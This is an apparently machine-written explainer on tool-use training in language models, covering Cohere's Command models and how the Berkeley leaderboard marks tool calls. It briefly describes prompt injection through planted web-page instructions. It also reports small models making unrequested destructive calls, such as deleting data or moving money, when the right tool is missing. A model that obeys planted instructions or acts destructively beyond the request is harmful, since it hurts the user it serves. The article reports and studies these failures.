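# Tool-use training in language models: multi-step tool calls, the option not to call, and the reliability of structured actions

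## How a language model calls a tool

A tool call, also known as a function call, is a short piece of structured text in which a language model names an external function and provides the values that function needs. The function, or tool, may be a search engine, a calculator, a customer database or a payment service. Separate software reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text.

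A language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Without tools, it cannot look up new information or carry out actions. Lambert's *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, gives an example of each limit. The question "Who is the president today?" may concern events later than the model's training data. A request to move research papers from a downloads folder into another directory and rename them by date requires changing files, which the model cannot do by generating text alone.

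### One request from start to finish

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in Paris. Before the conversation starts, a developer writes a description of a tool. It contains a name, get_weather, a sentence on the tool's purpose, and a schema, which formally specifies the fields a call must have and their types. This schema requires a location, written as text, and units, which must be either "celsius" or "fahrenheit". The harness, the software around the model, puts the description in the prompt with the user's question. Tool descriptions take up space in the prompt and cost money, and OpenAI suggests offering fewer than twenty functions at the start of a turn.

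The model now writes a call where it might have written a sentence. Companies wrap their calls differently, but the core is usually JSON, a common notation for structured data:

```
{"name": "get_weather",
 "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "units": "celsius"}}
```

Then the model stops. The harness parses the text to find the name and the arguments, and runs the code that the developer attached to get_weather. That code returns a temperature of 25 and the unit C. The harness adds the call and the result to the conversation and sends all of it back to the model, which then writes a reply for the user: "The weather in Paris today is 25C."

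The model never contacted a weather service. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model does not receive the tool's code, only its schema and whatever comes back. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, but the model still only writes the call, and other software executes it. A mistaken call therefore does nothing until a harness executes it, and a developer can add a check or a request for the user's approval before that happens.

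A model's benchmark score also depends on the harness. In the 2026 lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, Lambert cites an NVIDIA experiment in which one model scored 3.8% on a set of software repair tasks in one harness and 34.6% in another, before any further training.

### Several calls, together or in sequence

The Paris request is single-step tool use, in which the model makes one round of calls and then answers. In multi-step use, the harness keeps running calls and returning results until the model writes a reply that contains no call. The full record of messages, reasoning, calls and results is a trajectory. Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, was trained in mock office software where, according to Lambert, a single trajectory could span thousands of tool calls.

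If the user asks about Paris and Bogotá, neither lookup depends on the other, so the model can issue both calls in parallel, in one step. These calls form an action list, which is a structured list of one or more calls. Other requests require calls in a particular order. Cohere's *Usage patterns for tool use (function calling)* gives the example of a user asking what revenue the most valuable company in the United States had in 2023. The model should identify the company with one search before searching for the revenue. If it issues both calls at once, it has to guess the company's name. Even when it waits, an error in the first result can lead it to make a correctly formed second call about the wrong company.

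### Four choices at each step

A model with tools on offer need not use them. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, a test of such decisions, distinguish four kinds of response, and small changes to the Paris request produce all of them:

- Call a tool. The user asks for the current weather in Paris and get_weather is available.
- Answer directly. The user asks which country Paris is in, and the model can reply from its training.
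- Ask the user. The request is "What's the weather like?", with no place. The schema requires a location, and the model should ask for one and not make one up.
- Say that it cannot be done. The user wants the weather, but the only tool on offer looks up customer orders.

In most systems, the model answers directly by writing prose, and the harness detects no call in it. Cohere's Command R+ instead had a separate tool for answering directly. OpenAI and Cohere also let developers remove the choice, with one setting that forces at least one call and another that forbids calls. Forcing a call is risky when the user has left out a required detail, such as the city, because the model must still put something in the location field.

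### Three kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs. For the Paris request, the example consists of the tool description, the user's question and the correct call, and training makes each token of that call more probable given the text before it. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a later Cohere model, describes the usual practice of counting only the output, not the prompt, towards the training error. Lambert notes that developers typically exclude tool results as well, so the model learns to write the request for a temperature but not to predict "25". This stage teaches the format and the basic choice of tool, but its token-by-token standard of correctness is crude. A call that lists the units before the location counts as a deviation from the example, even though it does exactly the same job.

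Preference tuning uses two outputs for the same prompt and trains the model to favour the better one. For a prompt about the weather in Paris, the preferred output might be the call to get_weather, and the rejected one a fluent sentence with a made-up temperature. Such pairs suit questions of judgement, because the worse output may be correctly formed. For Command A, Cohere chose the better output by majority vote among at least three annotators. Lambert credits the method with improving decisions about when to call a tool and when to answer directly. By 2026, however, Lambert describes it as less popular than before, with the most advanced developers concentrating on reinforcement learning.

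In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can score the Paris call by comparing it with a reference call. It can also let the model finish a multi-step task and score only the outcome. This second method requires a realistic place for the model to practise. The developers of Kimi K3 created more than 51 million sandboxes, or isolated practice computers, while training it.

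### How GRPO compares outputs

A score means little without a standard of comparison. An older reinforcement learning method, PPO, trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dispenses with the second model. GRPO samples several outputs for one prompt and measures each against the rest of its group:

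advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training then raises the probability of every token in an output if the output's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the changes moderate.

*DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. Two papers from 2025 supply contrasting scoring rules. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, give 1 if the format is right and the tool name and all arguments match the reference, in whatever order, and 0 otherwise. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, give between −3 and 4, with partial credit for the format, the tool name, the parameter names and their values. Applied to four invented outputs for the Paris request, the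 rules give these results:

| Output | 0/1 score | Advantage | Graded score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| get_weather, "Paris, France", celsius | 1 | +1.73 | 4 | +1.03 |
| get_weather, "Paris, Texas", celsius | 0 | −0.58 | 2.5 | +0.45 |
| get_weather, "Paris, France", no units | 0 | −0.58 | 1.75 | +0.17 |
| No call, made-up temperature | 0 | −0.58 | −3 | −1.65 |

Under the 0/1 rule, all three mistakes count the same. Under the graded rule, the call for Texas has a positive advantage, so training reinforces it even though it is wrong. Its score is above the group's average because the made-up temperature lowered that average. Once the model usually gets the city right, the same call will score below its group's average, and training will make it less likely.

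Partial credit matters most on hard requests. If all four outputs fail, the 0/1 rule gives each a zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends graded scores for that reason, but also reports a run in which the graded reward held at 0.50 while accuracy fell. Experiments on tool calls have not settled which kind of scoring works better. Zhang and colleagues found the 0/1 rule the most effective of those they tried, but Qian and colleagues found that finer-grained scores made learning more stable and more effective. The two groups used different training set-ups, so their results need not conflict.

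A scoring rule must also cover cases where the model should not call a tool. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) gives a reply full marks in these cases if it follows the required reasoning template and cannot be parsed as a call. This discourages needless calls, but it gives the same score to a good answer, a false answer and a question to the user. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains models to check scientific claims, penalises malformed calls and failed executions separately, and rewards trajectories that use few calls compared with the best correct ones in their group.

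### Origins: ReAct and Toolformer

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), one of two papers that shaped the present practice, prompted Google's PaLM model with a few worked examples that alternated written reasoning with actions. The model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer, and it received each result before writing its next piece of reasoning. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two or more passages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 25.7% for actions without reasoning and 29.4% for reasoning without actions. Access to Wikipedia therefore did not improve accuracy on HotpotQA over reasoning alone, but it changed the kinds of errors the model made. In the failures the researchers examined, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of those from the reasoning-only method and none of those from ReAct, which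 more often reasoned badly or repeated itself in a loop.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the explanation for ReAct's success in planning tasks and attributed that success to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems. ReAct's pattern of alternating reasoning and action remained in use, and Command A roughly follows it.

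*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) taught a model to use tools through training, with only a handful of human examples per tool. The model inserted possible calls into ordinary text, and the researchers executed them. For example, in a sentence stating that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, a calculator call just before "29%" returns 0.29 and makes the next words easier to predict. The researchers kept a call only if including it with its result lowered the prediction error on the following text by a set margin, compared with both no call and the call without its result. They then fine-tuned the model on the text containing the calls they had kept.

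Toolformer, which has 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 40.4% on one set of arithmetic word problems, compared with 14.0% for GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. The filter was only a proxy for usefulness, since one search returned an irrelevant passage about a rock single and still made the text easier to predict. Because the researchers sampled each call independently, the training data contained no examples of one tool's output serving as another's input, and Toolformer could not chain tools in this way.

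### Ways a call can go wrong

Six kinds of failure can follow from even so simple a request as the weather in Paris, or from its close relatives.

- Unparseable text. The model leaves out a brace or a quotation mark, and the harness cannot read the call. Constrained decoding, which blocks at each token every continuation that would break the format, targets this error.
- The wrong tool. The model picks a tool for air quality, or calls one that nobody provided, an error known as tool hallucination.
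- A wrong argument. "Paris, Texas" is valid text in a valid field, so the call satisfies the schema and returns an accurate temperature for the wrong town.
- A call that was not needed. The model searches the web to find out which country Paris is in. Such overcalling adds at least one round trip between model and harness, and often a fee.
- A call that the model should not have made. The user has not named a city, or has asked for the cancellation of "my booking" while holding two. The right course is to abstain from the task, by declining or by asking what the user means.
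- A harmful consequence. Looking up the weather changes nothing, but tools can also send money or delete files. A call of that kind may be valid in every field and still do damage, because the user intends harm or because someone has planted instructions in a web page that an earlier call retrieved, an attack known as prompt injection. A harness without further checks executes it exactly as it executed the call for Paris.

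## Command R+ and its direct-answer tool

Command R+ is a 104-billion-parameter language model that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, released in April 2024. Anyone may download its weights for non-commercial use, and Cohere also published the prompt format it used to train the model to call tools. Readers can therefore see all the text between a user's question and a tool call, including the few words that allow the model to call no tool.

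### The single-step format

Cohere Labs describes single-step tool use in the Command R+ model card, the documentation that accompanies the weights. The model runs once to produce the tool calls and again to turn their results into an answer.

The prompt for picking tools begins with general rules and a style guide. It then lists the tools as Python function signatures, each with a comment on what the function does. The card's example has two:

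```python
def internet_search(query: str) -> List[Dict]
def directly_answer() -> List[Dict]
```

The user's question, about the biggest penguin in the world, comes next, followed by a final instruction to write "Action:" and then a JSON list of actions. The model may use any tool any number of times, but should aim for "the minimum number of necessary actions". If the other tools are unnecessary, it should use directly_answer. That tool takes no parameters, and its comment describes it as a call to an ordinary chatbot that has no tools and replies based on the conversation so far.

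For the penguin question, the model writes an action list with one search in it:

```
Action: [{"tool_name": "internet_search",
          "parameters": {"query": "biggest penguin in the world"}}]
```

If the user had only written "hello", a correct list in the same format would be:

```
Action: [{"tool_name": "directly_answer", "parameters": {}}]
```

A model of this size can probably name the emperor penguin from its training, without a search. But in Cohere's *Prompting Command R and R+*, which continues the same example to its answer, the search results also mention the extinct colossus penguin, which weighed up to 115 kg, and the answer includes it with a citation. The search was therefore necessary only if the user wanted sources rather than a quick fact. When asked for the minimum number of actions, the model has to guess which the user wants.

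The final instruction also misspells the tool's name as `directly-answer`, while the function signature has an underscore. The same mismatch appears in the prompting guide and in the card that Cohere Labs published for an updated model in August 2024. A harness that requires an exact match would treat the hyphenated name as a hallucinated tool. Accepting both spellings is probably safer than correcting the prompt, because Cohere Labs warns that departing from the template may reduce performance.

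### The streamed-songs example

The model needs Cohere's multi-step mode when one call depends on the result of another. According to Cohere's *Single-step vs Multi-step*, that mode allows up to 15 steps of tool calls before the final answer, while single-step mode allows only one.

The multi-step prompt for Command R+ has the model label each part of its work. The model writes a Plan once, at the start, and then an Action. The harness returns the result of the action as an Observation, and the model then writes a Reflection. Cohere explains that the model uses the Reflection to review what it has found and decide whether to change the plan. The cycle repeats until the model writes its final response.

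Cohere's example follows one question through four steps. A user asks for the age and citizenship of the artists behind the three most streamed songs on Spotify in 2023, and points to a data file covering ten years of songs. The model has three tools: web search, a Python interpreter and directly_answer.

1. The model plans to find the three songs with Python code and then to find the artists' ages and citizenship. Its first action opens the file and prints a description of the contents.
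2. In its reflection, the model lists four columns: track name, artist name, release date and streams. It then writes code to select the songs from 2023, sort them by streams and print the artists of the top three.
3. The reflection names five artists, because two of the songs are collaborations. The model issues seven web searches in a single action list.
4. With the search results in hand, the model makes no further calls and writes an answer with citations.

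The searches and the answer compare as follows:

| Artists | Searches for age | Searches for citizenship | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miley Cyrus | 2 | 1 | 30, American |
| Eslabon Armado, Peso Pluma | 1 | 1 | Neither fact found |
| Shakira, Bizarrap | 1 | 1 | 45, Colombian; 24, Argentine |

One of the seven searches, "Miley Cyrus age", is a duplicate. The multi-step instruction does not repeat the request for the minimum number of actions, though a harness could easily drop identical calls before running them. The missing facts in the answer are a more serious problem. The model had combined Eslabon Armado and Peso Pluma in one query for each fact. When those queries failed, it had twelve steps of tool calls left and could have searched for each name separately, but it stopped. The answer did state that the facts were missing, and the model did not invent them.

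Other mistakes are harder to see. The code in the second step keeps only songs released in 2023, which is not what the user asked for. It would remove a 2022 hit that people kept playing throughout 2023 before producing the ranking that all seven searches depend on. The code also filters on a released_year column, which is not among the four columns the model had just listed. The final answer lists Bizarrap as 24, born on 28 August 1998, and Miley Cyrus as 30, born on 23 November 1992. Both were a year older than stated when Command R+ came out.

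These errors all fit the format of an action list, and a schema check would miss them. The schema is also slightly inconsistent, because the Python tool's parameter is named query in the signature but code in the comment below it. The model used code, so its calls would work only in a harness that expected that name. Cohere printed placeholders instead of the tool results, so readers can't tell which searches failed or whether the code ran as printed. The example illustrates a format and is weak evidence of how well the model performs.

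### An explicit way to call nothing

The model ended the streamed-songs task by writing the label for a final answer, without using directly_answer. The multi-step format always allows this, but the single-step prompt does not, because it ends with an instruction to write a list of actions whatever the user has written.

If internet_search is the only tool and the user writes "hello", the instruction still requires a list of tool calls, and training has made the model likely to write one. The easiest list to write contains a search for "hello". Adding directly_answer lets the model decline to search while still writing a list in the same format. This matters even more when software enforces the format through constrained decoding, because the model then can't decline unless the format includes a way to do so.

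A named tool for answering directly also gives developers an explicit output to train on. In supervised fine-tuning, the target output for a greeting can be a call to directly_answer, and preference tuning can rank that call above an unnecessary search. Cohere Labs reports that it trained Command R+ to recognise directly_answer as a signal that the model will not use any of its other tools, and gives greetings and clarifying questions as examples of when to use it.

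The tool also simplifies the harness, which can compare the tool's name with a single string to detect that there is nothing to execute. LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, does this. Its Cohere harness always lists directly_answer in the prompt but never turns it into an action, so the tool needs no code of its own there.

However, the model may use directly_answer to answer the user, ask for a missing detail or explain that it cannot help. A harness cannot distinguish these cases from the call alone.

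It is unknown how much the direct-answer tool improves the model's decisions. Neither the original model card nor the August 2024 card includes a test with and without it. Cohere gave no figures when it claimed that the August models made better decisions about "whether or not to use a tool", or when it later described Command R7B, a smaller model, as good at avoiding unnecessary calls.

The launch benchmarks don't show whether directly_answer contributed to the model's scores. *Command R+* (2024), a blog post by a Cohere researcher, reports that the model outperformed GPT-4 Turbo on public tests of tool use, and shows results from Microsoft's ToolTalk and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. According to a footnote in Cohere's announcement, *Introducing Command R+ A Scalable LLM Built for Business*, success on ToolTalk depended on making all the expected calls and avoiding calls with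 unwanted side effects. For the Berkeley test, Cohere averaged the success rate over the categories in which the calls are actually run.

### Would an empty list or plain text do as well?

The argument for directly_answer supports having an explicit way to call nothing, but this need not be a tool. An empty list would also work, since it is valid JSON, trainers can use it as a target output, and a harness can recognise it immediately. It also rules out contradictory output, whereas the Command R+ format does not prevent a list that contains both a search and directly_answer.

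Replying in plain text has the advantage of taking one model run instead of two. A call to directly_answer contains no text for the user, so the model has to run again to write the reply.

One argument for the named tool is that its description specifies when to use it, and the model chooses it as it would any other tool. Cohere Labs points out that developers can also rename or remove it. An empty list is more ambiguous, because the model may have decided to call nothing or may have failed to produce anything useful. These arguments are reasonable, but only an experiment could show whether they matter for a model trained equally thoroughly on each format.

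Cohere soon replaced the directly_answer tool with plain-text responses. Its *Using Command R7B on Hugging Face* documents a December 2024 model that has no such tool and at each turn writes either a plan with an action list or a response to the user. *Using Command A on Hugging Face* describes the same arrangement for a larger model from March 2025, and again mentions greetings and clarifying questions as times to respond without tools.

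The prompt for these later models still explicitly allows them to skip the cycle of actions and results if no suitable call is available or needed. It also includes an instruction to omit the written plan when replying directly. Special markers enclose an action list, so software can still separate calls from prose. The parser for Cohere's models in Docs.rs' *tool_parser/parsers/cohere.rs* finds calls by looking for those markers.

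The new prompts include a different pretend tool, named direct-injected-document. When a developer supplies documents, the template adds a call to this tool, as if the model had made it, and presents the documents as the result. The tool's description forbids the model to call it. Cohere had used directly_answer to make a reply look like a tool call, and here it makes a document upload look like one, so the model can handle both in a format it already knows.

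A model that can reply directly may still do so when it should call a tool. In the Command A guide, a user asks for a sales summary for 29 September 2023 and for details of the products in the electronics category. Two tools fit the request, and the model correctly calls both in one step. Cohere also shows a possible direct response, in which the model offers to find the information and asks whether the user is sure about using the tools. The user had already given every necessary detail, so the question would only cause delay.

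Other parts of the prompt influence the choice. The default instructions for Command R7B in conversational mode tell it to ask a follow-up question when the input is ambiguous. In a separate mode for tasks such as extraction and translation, the instructions tell it to do its best and not to ask. A developer who uses that mode for a system that can change bookings therefore discourages the model from asking which booking the user means.

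### Training on a fixed template

Cohere Labs trained Command R+ in tool use with a mixture of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Single-step and multi-step use have separate templates, and the warning about departing from the template applies to both. Such training makes an output more likely after a particular sequence of text, so its effect may weaken when that sequence changes. According to *Command R+*, developers can still add a new tool by providing its name, definition and arguments, without worked examples.

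The cards for Command R+ go no further into the training data. For Command A, which has 111 billion parameters, Cohere describes the data in more detail. Each training example is a trajectory with these parts:

- the user's request, the available tools and any custom instructions
- a passage of reasoning about which tools to use and how to fill in their parameters
- the tool calls and their results, either in parallel or in sequence
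- a final response that cites the results

The examples, in several languages, cover running code, working with user-uploaded documents, and using general software services. Cohere's own annotators, specially trained in the ReAct pattern of alternating reasoning and action, wrote or judged part of the data. Several annotators reviewed each human-annotated example before it was used for supervised fine-tuning. The preference data are based on the majority votes described earlier.

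Cohere also generated whole trajectories with language models and used other language models to judge their quality. This is much cheaper than human review, but a judge can miss the same kinds of errors as the model it assesses. Someone skimming the streamed-songs trajectory could easily miss the confusion between songs released in 2023 and songs streamed in 2023, and a model judge might miss it too.

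After supervised fine-tuning came preference tuning with a method called Contrastive Policy Gradient. For a prompt *x* and a possible output *y*, it starts from an adjusted reward:

adjusted reward = R(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x))

R is the ordinary reward. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the output, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a fixed reference model. The number β sets the price of moving away from the reference. With *k* outputs for the same prompt, the training error is:

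loss = (1 ÷ (k − 1)) × the sum, over all pairs of outputs, of (difference in adjusted reward)²

Training reduces this loss by making the adjusted rewards equal. For the earlier request about the weather in Paris, suppose a correct call has a reward of 1 and a made-up temperature has a reward of 0. At the start, the model is identical to the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is (1 − 0)² = 1. With β at 0.5, the loss reaches zero when the logarithm for the correct call exceeds the logarithm for the made-up temperature by 2. The odds of the correct call against the made-up temperature are then about 7.4 (e²) times what they were in the reference model, and increasing them further would raise the loss again. With β at 0.25, the loss would reach zero at about 55 (e⁴) times the reference odds.

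GRPO, described earlier, samples new outputs from the model during training. Contrastive Policy Gradient can do this too, but it also accepts outputs from any other source. Cohere used it offline for tool use, on a fixed collection of outputs and judgements, so it did not have to run tools during this stage. But if the model starts making a new mistake during tuning, such as issuing the same search twice, the collection may contain no comparison that discourages it.

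Cohere's method produced a model, Command A, that roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading rival at the time, on one measure of tool use but fell well short on another. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service tasks, Cohere reports 51.7% for Command A and 51.2% for GPT-4o. On the Berkeley leaderboard, Command A scored 63.8% and GPT-4o 72.1%.

### Command A+ and the tool_choice setting

Cohere released Command A+ on 20 May 2026. The model has 218 billion parameters, with 25 billion active per token, and was post-trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the model card, Cohere Labs recommends describing tools in JSON schema. The card's example contains no directly_answer tool, so Command A+ keeps the design of Command R7B and Command A.

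To show how the model handles a question that needs no tool, Cohere gives it a documentation search tool and asks, "What's 2+2?" The model answers 4. The harness finds no tool calls in the reply, so the multi-step loop ends before its first round and the harness prints the text.

From Command R7B onwards, Cohere's tool_choice setting lets developers force tool calls with REQUIRED or forbid them with NONE. If the developer leaves it out, the model decides. With REQUIRED, the model would have to search the documentation even for simple arithmetic it could do without a tool. Leaving REQUIRED on throughout the loop would also cause trouble, since the loop ends only when the model makes no call. REQUIRED is better suited to a single step where the developer already knows a call is necessary, such as looking up an account before discussing it. NONE is suitable when the developer wants the model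 only to write up results.

Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports large gains over Command A Reasoning, an earlier model in the family. The score on the telecoms tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, rose from 37% to 85%. On Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks, it rose from 3% to 25%. Cohere also ran internal tests in North, its workplace software, with language models as judges. Accuracy in answering business questions from connected file systems improved by 20%, the quality of spreadsheet analysis by 32%, and a score for using stored information from earlier sessions rose from 39% to 54%.

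Cohere ran the two public tests with their standard or published settings, so their results are easier to compare with other companies' figures than the internal results are. The gains cannot be traced to any single change because Command A+ differs from its predecessor in architecture and size as well as training. The results also provide little evidence about unnecessary calls, since a model can complete a task and still run the same search twice.

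## How the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard marks a tool call

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a public test of tool calling maintained by the Gorilla project at the University of California, Berkeley. Salesforce's *BFCL Audio*, a post co-written by two of the leaderboard's creators, traces it to 2022. The Berkeley group could not find an open model that called functions reliably without worked examples, so it trained one and then needed a way to test it. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the test as the de facto standard in its field. Cohere used it to evaluate both Command R+ and Command A.

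### Comparing a call with a reference answer

For most single requests, the marking software compares the structure of the model's call with a reference answer, without running the call. Patil and colleagues explain that this lets the test cover thousands of functions.

The comparison uses an abstract syntax tree, a representation of code as a structure of named parts. Converting a call into a tree discards details such as spacing and keeps the function's name, the argument names and their values. For the earlier request about the weather in Paris, a reference answer could list these permitted values:

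```
get_weather
  location: "Paris, France" or "Paris"
  units:    "celsius"
```

Suppose the model writes `get_weather(units="celsius", location="Paris, France")`. The software then works through four checks:

1. It parses the text into a tree. Text that it cannot read as a call fails.
2. It compares the function's name with the reference.
3. It checks that the required arguments are present and that the schema allows every argument in the call.
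4. It checks that each value has the right type and is among the permitted values.

The call passes, although its arguments are in the opposite order to the reference. Tree matching allows for reordered arguments and differences in formatting but is strict about types, as *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) notes. If get_weather also took a number of days, 3 would pass and "3", in quotation marks, would fail. Other versions of the Paris call would fare as follows:

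| Change to the call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "paris, france" | Pass | Matching ignores capital letters |
| "Paris, Texas" | Fail | The value is not on the list |
| No units | Fail | A required argument is missing |
| get_air_quality | Fail | Wrong function |
| "Paris, Île-de-France" | Fail | Right city, but not on the list |

Some requests need several calls, and *Reasoning through Exploration* reports that one bad call fails the whole item. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) breaks down the errors of three models, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, on 200 such items. The model trained on ToolACE wrote the wrong number of calls, usually too few, on 36% of items, compared with 5.5% and 10% for the other two. On another 7% to 10% of items, each model wrote the right number of calls but got a name or value wrong. Unreadable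 output accounted for at most 2% of items.

### Correct calls that fail

The last row of the table points to a weakness of the method, since whoever writes a reference answer must anticipate every acceptable value. In *Switchcraft*, a Microsoft-led paper on choosing the cheapest adequate model for each request, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) examined calls that the BFCL software had rejected. One listed two search keywords in the opposite order to the reference. Another left out a page number of 0, which the tool's description gave as the default. A third had a date of birth without the final "Z" that marks universal time.

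The researchers wrote a more tolerant checker and ran both it and the official checker on the same output from OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat. On 2,351 single-turn BFCL items, the official checker scored the model at 84.13% and theirs scored it at 86.73%. Their checker accepted 67 calls that the official one rejected, and rejected 6 that the official one accepted.

The gap was much larger on other datasets. On Glaive, a collection of 83,814 examples, the official checker gave 43.99% and the new, tolerant one gave 88.46%. On ConFETTI, a set of human-written conversations, the figures were 0% and 53.16%. One cause is that BFCL labels a nested group of fields "dict", and its checker aborts when it meets the usual label, "object". Researchers who use the official checker on other data, or to give rewards in reinforcement learning, may therefore penalise large numbers of correct calls. The tolerant checker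 could let real mistakes through, because it accepts some phrases on the basis that they are close in meaning to the reference.

### Running the call instead

Another way to mark a call is to execute it and check the result. The *BFCL-v3* documentation for EvalScope, an independent evaluation tool, lists both this method and tree matching for single requests. Executing calls makes it possible to accept one that the reference answer does not cover and to detect a well-formed one that fails when it runs.

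However, the marks then depend on outside services. IBM's *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) reports that tests using web services were brittle because the services were sometimes unavailable or limited the number of calls. It also raises concerns about the Java and JavaScript questions. According to SourceForge's copy of the release notes, the maintainers updated the expected results for the web services and reworded the Java and JavaScript questions.

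The current version, V4, has no separate category for executed single calls, so it has no direct counterpart to Cohere's 2024 average for Command R+, which covered only executed categories.

### Comparing the state of a simulated system

In a conversation with several requests, different sequences of calls may produce the same result, so BFCL runs its multi-turn tasks in eight simulated services, including a file system, a messaging service, a trading account and a travel agency. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examined the code that marks these tasks.

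The software creates two copies of the services in the same starting state. It runs the model's calls on one copy and the reference calls on the other. After each user message, it makes two comparisons:

- The visible state of both copies must match. This covers actions such as deleting a file or placing an order.
- Every result that the reference calls returned must also appear among the results the model has received so far, in any order. This covers lookups, which leave the state unchanged.

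Agarwal and colleagues quote a BFCL conversation in which the user adds Omega Industries to a watchlist and later asks to buy 150 shares at the current price. The correct calls look up the price, $457.23, and place a buy order. An order to sell, or to buy 1,500 shares, would fail because it would leave the account in the wrong state.

Looking up the price twice would pass, because extra calls aren't penalized if the final state is right. A model can even delete a file and recreate it without losing marks. The only limit is on length, which EvalScope caps at 20 steps per turn. State checking is therefore a poor measure of overcalling. It also doesn't cover some hidden details, such as which folder the file system has open, so a move to the wrong folder goes undetected unless it makes a later call go wrong.

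### Missing functions and missing parameters

The multi-turn tasks come in four sets of 200 conversations each. One is the basic set, and another adds a lot of irrelevant material to the context. The other two each add a turn in which the model cannot yet do what the user wants.

In the missing-function set, the harness withholds a necessary tool and reveals it later. In the missing-parameter set, the user leaves out a necessary detail, such as the number of shares to buy, and supplies it in the next message. In the added turn of either set, the model should explain what is missing rather than make a call. The next message is written in advance, so it arrives however the model replies.

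Some models use a different tool when the right one is missing. Kovalenko and Redchych counted unrequested destructive calls, which they define as calls that delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act in the physical world. xLAM-2-3B, a small model tuned for tool calling, made 17 in the basic set and 129 in the missing-function set. For the larger Llama-xLAM-2-8B, the count rose from 48 to 104.

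### From V1 to V4

The first version of the leaderboard introduced tree matching. V2 added "live" items, which companies and hobbyists contributed, and V3 added the multi-turn conversations. V4 added web search, memory and format sensitivity. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* gives the weights in the overall score and the number of items in each category:

| Part | Contents | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
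| Non-live | Single requests written by experts | 1,150 | 10% |
| Live | Single requests from contributors | 1,351 | 10% |
| Hallucination | Requests that no available tool fits | 1,124 | 10% |
| Multi-turn | Conversations in simulated services | 800 | 30% |
| Agentic | Web search (200) and memory (465) | 665 | 40% |

The search results include short extracts in only half of the web search tasks. The memory tasks use three kinds of storage: labelled entries, a store that the model searches by meaning, and a running summary. Format sensitivity, which tests whether a model copes with changes in the format of its instructions and calls, does not count towards the overall score.

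An agentic item counts on average about eight times as much as a live one. Single requests, including those that no tool fits, now make up only 30% of the total score. The same model's overall score can therefore change considerably between versions, so a V4 total is not comparable with an earlier one.

### Marking the decision not to call

The hallucination part tests irrelevance detection, the ability to recognise that no available tool suits the request. In an example from EvalScope, the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and height of 5 metres. The only tool calculates body mass index from weight and height. The reference answer is empty, so the model passes if it makes no call.

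There are 240 irrelevance items from V1 and 884 live ones from V2. Only 16 items, under the name live relevance, test the opposite case, in which a suitable tool is available and the model should call it. Two models that ignore the request altogether would get these results:

| Category | Items | Model that never calls | Model that always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | 240 | 100% | 0% |
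| Live irrelevance | 884 | 100% | 0% |
| Live relevance | 16 | 0% | Up to 100% |

If all 1,140 items were pooled, a model that never calls a tool would score 98.6%. A high irrelevance score is therefore informative only alongside evidence that the same model calls tools when it should. The relevance score is weak evidence of this, because a single item changes it by more than six percentage points. The 1,351 live requests that require a correct call are a better comparison.

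Live relevance does not count towards the overall score, according to EvalScope, so a model that never calls a tool would receive full marks for hallucination, worth 10 points out of 100. It would get nothing for the single requests that need calls, and almost certainly nothing for the conversations. Kovalenko and Redchych saw this with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The software could extract no calls from its output, and it scored zero on all four multi-turn sets. In the agentic part, a model that made no calls could earn points only for questions it answered without searching or consulting its memory store.

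The triangle example also shows that an irrelevant tool can be easy to spot. The harder items offer a tool that overlaps with the request. One of the three fine-tuned models in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* called a tool named lawsuit_search when asked about traffic laws in Texas. The three models made unwanted calls on 17, 11 and 6 of the 240 items, so even the worst scored about 93%. When2Call uses closer mismatches for this reason.

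Another limitation of the irrelevance test is that any reply without a call passes, regardless of its content. In the triangle example, a reply passes whether it gives the correct area of 25 square metres, gives a wrong area or refuses to answer. A model may therefore score well on this test while giving unhelpful or made-up answers.

### Scores from 2026

Kovalenko and Redchych, at the Czech Technical University in Prague, ran the multi-turn tasks themselves and published the results in November 2026. They also calculated a stricter score, which fails any conversation with an unrequested destructive call or a repeated action such as posting the same message twice. The table gives averages over the four sets:

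| Model | Official marking | Stricter marking |
|---|---|---|
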